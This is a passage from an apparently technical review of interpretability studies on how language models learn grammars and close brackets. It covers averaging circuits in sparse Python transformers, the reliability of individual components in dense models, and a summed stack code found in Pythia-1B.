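The √V scaling can be derived for a simple model with one adjustable score per token pair. A given first token appears in about 1/V of the examples, so the average gradient for its pairs is proportional to 1/V. The random variation in that gradient shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√V. Adam, the usual training method, divides each update by the typical size of the gradient, so the score changes by about (1/V)/(1/√V) = 1/√V per step and needs about √V steps. This argument covers pairs of neighboring tokens, and Hernandez Moreno and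 Cagnetta have no corresponding derivation for the V³ stage.

The 2026 result may explain why Schulz and colleagues saw parallel learning. Most nonterminals in their grammars have only a few rules, and special tokens often mark where a subgrammar begins and ends. Such grammars are closer to the sparse case, where a model can learn different levels together. The comparison is only suggestive, because the sparse grammars in the 2026 experiment had four-token strings and no recursion.

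The studies also measure different things. Schulz and colleagues add up errors on all the tokens in a subgrammar, while the level-by-level studies measure how much context a model uses to predict a single token. A large subgrammar's total error can start falling as soon as the model learns relations between neighboring tokens, even if it learns the long-range relations much later. Two subgrammars could therefore improve in parallel while the model learns each of them level by level.

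"Level" can also refer to how broad a category is. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on a small artificial grammar first learned overly general patterns. The models treated all members of a broad category as interchangeable and predicted sequences that never occurred in training. Learning broad categories before narrow ones is compatible with learning short-range relations before long-range ones.

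The parallel and level-by-level accounts would conflict only if they predicted different curves for the same quantity in the same grammar. Researchers could test this by training one architecture on nested subgrammars, varying the number of rules per nonterminal, and measuring each subgrammar's total error and how much each additional stretch of context helps. If sparsity explains the difference, adding rules should produce plateaus in the use of distant context, though the subgrammars' total errors might still fall at the same time.

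## Bracket tracking in models trained on code and text

A model trained on a formal bracket language only has to learn to match brackets, while a model trained on code or English has to learn much else and uses most of its parameters for other purposes. Three studies have examined how such models close brackets. Two test how many brackets a model closes, which is a counting problem. The third tests which type of bracket it closes, which requires a stack.

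### Counting list brackets in Python

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it practical to trace a computation by hand.

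In one of their tasks, the model has to finish either a flat list or a list nested inside another. It chooses between a token with one closing bracket and a token with two. To find the parts responsible, the researchers fixed as many activations as possible at their average values while keeping the model accurate on the task. They then simplified the result by hand and described three steps:

1. **Detection.** The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three entries of the residual stream. A head in layer 2 combines them into a value that is large at opening brackets.
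2. **Averaging.** This head's queries are nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it attends about equally to every token. Its output is the average of the detector over the context, which it writes to a single "list depth" entry.
3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses that entry as its query. The head also has an attention sink, an extra learned score in the softmax that has no token behind it. When the depth signal is weak, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the signal is strong, attention moves to the tokens, and the head raises the probability of two closing brackets.

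The second step is the running average from the depth-counting constructions, in a model that never trained on a formal language.

To illustrate how the threshold works and how it can fail, suppose the second head multiplies the average by 60 to get each token's attention score, and the sink's score is 8.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Score | Attention not on the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
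| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 3 | 12% |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 6 | 73% |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 3 | 21% |
| Flat list after a stray opening bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 6 | 73% |

The last two rows show errors that Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit and then produced. When a code comment before a flat list contained unmatched opening brackets, the model closed the list with two brackets. When a nested list was very long, the model closed it with only one, because the extra tokens had diluted the average. The long-list error occurred in the full model as well as the pruned circuit, and it correlated with the strength of the list-depth entry. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same error.

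Small transformers had the same difficulty with Dyck(1, 2). The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a Dyck(1, 4) model avoided it by using the start token's share of attention to measure length. The Python circuit has no equivalent step, so its threshold works only over a limited range of lengths.

The circuit may not measure depth. In the depth-counting constructions, closing brackets cancel earlier opening ones, but Gao and colleagues describe only a detector for opening brackets. If their description is complete, the average measures how common opening brackets are, and a closed list would raise it as much as a stray opening bracket does. Testing the model with matched brackets before the list would settle whether the circuit measures depth.

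### How far to trust the pruned circuit

Gao and colleagues say they are "reasonably confident" in their account of the bracket circuit. Their diagram of the circuit has seven nodes and four connections, but the parts they interpreted have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 connections.

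Some of what it leaves out is redundant. In layer 3, one head repeats the averaging and another copies the earlier result, so the researchers removed that layer's contribution and scaled up layer 2's. As a check, they replaced the layer 3 signal with a linear function of the layer 2 signal. This raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the layer 3 signal.

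Pruning can also produce a circuit that works differently from the full model, as Drori (2026) found in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori replicated the main results on three English-language tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended uniformly, and the circuit worked because its values were large only at names. Gao and colleagues also report uniform attention combined with a detector in the values for lists.

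Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" had to follow female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned this rule. In these experiments, Drori set the removed activations to zero. Gao and colleagues instead replaced them with averages, which Drori suggests may give more faithful circuits.

The long-list error is therefore better evidence for averaging than the diagram is, because it occurred in the full model. Dense models make the same error, but this is only weak evidence that they average too. A head that looked up the opening brackets could also lose accuracy on a long list if each additional token took a little of its attention.

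### Closing a string by looking up its quote

Gao and colleagues found a lookup in another of their models, which had to close a Python string with a single or double quote. The first feed-forward layer computes two signals, one positive at any opening quote and one whose sign indicates the type of quote. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

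This circuit is the simplest form of stack-like attention. Only one string is open at a time, so the head can find the right quote without tracking nesting depth. To match nested brackets, the circuit would have to skip opening brackets that have already been closed, and it has no mechanism for doing so.

### Reliable and unreliable components

In the second study, *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven larger models with ordinary dense weights. The models had to complete lines of Python such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. All the models' tokenizers have single tokens for runs of one to four closing parentheses, so a model has to produce the right number in a single token. The table gives accuracy in percent.

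| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99 | 100 | 98 | 87 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

Size alone does not explain the failures, since GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, did worse with three parentheses than any of the smaller ones. Training data probably matters. CodeLlama-7b, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, scored 87% with four parentheses, compared with 1% for Llama2-7b.

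To find the source of the errors, the researchers measured what each attention head and feed-forward neuron adds to the scores of the four possible tokens. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it gave the right token the highest of the four scores, and as reliable if it was at least 70% accurate for at least two different numbers of parentheses.

Few components passed this test. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate for one number of parentheses, six for two numbers and one for all four. That last head was almost 100% accurate on every kind of prompt, while the full model averaged 96%. The model made errors despite having accurate components because its output adds up contributions from many components, and the unreliable ones sometimes outweighed the reliable ones.

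One neuron in CodeLlama shows why a component may be accurate on some prompts and harmful on others. Its output vector lowers the score of `)` and raises the scores of `)))` and `))))`. When one parenthesis is needed, the neuron's activation is negative (−1.04 on average), which reverses these effects and favors `)`. When four are needed, the activation is positive (1.29), which favors the right token but also `)))`. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion. Across the models, some components consistently promoted the right token, but all of them often promoted wrong ones too.

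The accurate CodeLlama head attends mainly to `print`, the name of the outermost unclosed function, rather than to the innermost one, which is at the top of the stack. The head can't get the count from `print`, because the causal mask makes the vector there the same whether one or four parentheses follow it. The count must come from the smaller contributions that later tokens make to the head's output, or from how the head divides its attention among them.

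### Strengthening the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues then ranked the components by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a constant between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the three-parenthesis and four-parenthesis prompts. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all the prompts, except GPT-2 Small on those with four parentheses. Strengthening neurons helped much less.

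The researchers strengthened the same heads for every prompt, yet accuracy with one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect. The gains must therefore come from the heads responding to something that differs between the prompts, not from a constant push toward longer runs.

The selected heads may track something other than nesting depth. No parenthesis closes before the answer in these prompts, so the depth equals the number of opening parentheses, and both rise with the length of the line. The prompts used to select the heads also differed from the test prompts only in the numbers to print. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

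On HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, strengthening 20 heads changed the scores as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama2-7b | 11.6% | 17.1% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.4% | 11.0% |

The benchmark has 164 problems, so the changes for CodeLlama and Pythia amount to one problem each. Strengthening the heads barely harmed general coding ability, but it also helped little outside the parenthesis task, except perhaps in Llama2-7b.

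Models may also contain several sets of heads that can each do the same job. In Pythia-6.9b, Rai and colleagues used two ranking methods to choose two non-overlapping sets of four heads. Strengthening either set raised accuracy to about 100%. However, strengthening some heads involved in the task can reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, also strengthening five heads that operate at earlier positions in the prompt lowered accuracy with four parentheses from about 100% to 4%.

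### A stack code in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues studied whether Pythia-1B keeps track of several bracket types, which neither counting study tests. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with eight heads each and was trained on a broad collection of text that includes source code. Without training it further, they prompted it with the word "Brackets:" followed by Dyck(2, 10) and Dyck(4, 16) strings.

At positions in Dyck(4, 16) where a closing bracket came next, the model's most probable token was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time and an opening bracket, which is usually also legal, 31.0% of the time. Among the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The 59.5% figure therefore understates the model's knowledge of the stack.

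To find the circuit, the researchers set each component's output to zero and measured the effect. They then restored components one by one until the model recovered 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They used attention patterns, probes and further interventions to assign 26 components to five stages. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
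| Encode the current bracket | Layer 0: feed-forward layer and all eight heads |
| Update the stack | Feed-forward layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the required type | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | Feed-forward layer 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | Feed-forward layers 13 to 15 |

The second stage writes a code for the stack that is a sum over its slots, numbered from the bottom. Each occupied slot adds one vector because it is occupied and another for its bracket type. After `[ ( ) { ( )`, where `[` and `{` are open, the code is

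constant + occupied₁ + square₁ + occupied₂ + curly₂

Ji and colleagues fitted this code for six slots and four types. The four type vectors in each slot sum to zero, so they span three dimensions, and the whole code spans 6 + 6 × 3 = 24 dimensions.

Removing these directions from the outputs of the second stage reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8% on strings not used in the fit. Removing random sets of directions of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. In a second test, the researchers took 15 later components and removed the three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets in the output. The table gives accuracy in percent for both tests.

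| Test strings | Intact model | Stack code removed | Output directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, up to 48 brackets | 61.4 | 14.8 | 39.3 |
| Synthetic, 128 tokens | 60.1 | 20.9 | 34.1 |
| Brackets in natural contexts | 83.6 | 58.2 | 76.8 |

On the short synthetic strings, removing the stack code also cut the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one by 63%, so the stack code helps the model choose the bracket type. The drop in accuracy here is weaker evidence, because accuracy could fall simply because the model predicts more opening brackets.

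The code resembles the summed stack that Wen and colleagues proved possible, but it is more compact than their version, which uses one coordinate for each slot and type. In a separate test with up to 15 nested brackets, ten directions captured 95% of the code. The type vectors for slot 15 were about six times as long as those for slot 1, so brackets nearer the top of a deep stack have more influence on the sum. Ji and colleagues did not test whether matched pairs cancel as the balance condition requires. The fitted code is an approximation that accounts for only 8% to 13% of the variance in the layers where they measured it.

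Pythia-1B also uses a form of lookup. In one layer 14 head, the opening bracket that must close next received the most attention in about 18% of cases, averaged over distances from 2 to 24. Replacing that bracket's key with the key of a different bracket type at the same position in another string reduced average attention to it from 0.18 to 0.06. The head therefore responds to the key's content and not only to its position. Its attention is still much more diffuse than in the small Dyck(20, 10) models.

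Among the 26 components, the last three feed-forward layers lower the score of the correct closing bracket on average, and removing the output directions from any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The prediction is a sum of helpful and harmful contributions, as in the models Rai and colleagues studied.

### How the circuit changes during training

Ji and colleagues repeated some of their measurements on checkpoints saved during the 143,000 steps of training. On strings with two bracket types, a linear probe on the untrained network explained 86% of the variance in nesting depth. For the distance to the last unclosed bracket, the figure was 3% before training and 68% by the end. A successful depth probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to match brackets.

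Individual heads also changed roles. Among three heads in layer 7, the one with the largest positive effect on the two-type task was different at step 1,000, at step 3,000 and at the end of training. A circuit found at one checkpoint may therefore include the wrong heads for another.

Backup components can also hide a group's importance when its members are removed one at a time. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads in the first layer together lowered the score difference between the correct and a wrong closing bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them individually added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the individual effects added up to 1.33.

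The study mainly aimed to test singular learning theory, which describes how tightly the training data constrain a network's parameters. When one measure of this constraint changed, how much the model relied on a component tended to change too, although much of this association came from a trend shared by the whole model.

The circuit was identified in one model, Pythia-1B, using synthetic strings unlike most of its training data. Removing the stack code also reduced accuracy in natural contexts, so the model uses some of the same directions there. But the natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, and the most important components were not always the same as for synthetic strings. The rank correlation between the components' effects in the two settings was 0.67.

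### Which mechanisms recur

The mechanisms from formal-language research appear in models trained on ordinary data to very different degrees.

| Mechanism | Models trained on formal languages | Models trained on code or text |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging to estimate depth | Found with one bracket type and in Shuffle-k | Found in a sparse Python model |
| Attending to the opener that determines the closer | Nearly all attention in many Dyck models | Clear for quotes, much weaker for nested brackets |
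| Summing the whole stack | Proved possible, but not identified in a trained model | A similar code affects predictions in Pythia-1B |
| Cancelling pairs layer by layer | Proved possible, but not reported in a trained model | Not reported |
| Combining parsed spans | Supported by probes and attention patterns | Not tested in these studies |

The tasks partly explain the differences. The Python model only has to predict how many brackets to close, and a rough count is usually enough. The Dyck strings given to Pythia-1B require the model to track the type of the last unclosed bracket, and the researchers found an encoding in it that includes bracket types.

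The small Dyck models rely on a single attention link to the stack top, and cutting it reduced their performance to chance. The larger models have overlapping and opposing components instead of relying on a single link. In Pythia-1B, removing the stack code from one feed-forward layer at a time lowered performance by 18.7 percentage points in layer 3 but by at most 2.5 in layers 1 and 2, while removing it from the whole group lowered performance by 46.6 points.

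This redundancy may come from the model's size rather than from ordinary training data. Many of the Dyck models had one head per layer and therefore little room for backups, while Pythia-1B has 128 heads. Training a network with Pythia-1B's architecture on Dyck(4, 16) alone and repeating the ablations could separate the two explanations. If that network also develops backup heads and opposing layers, size is enough to produce them.
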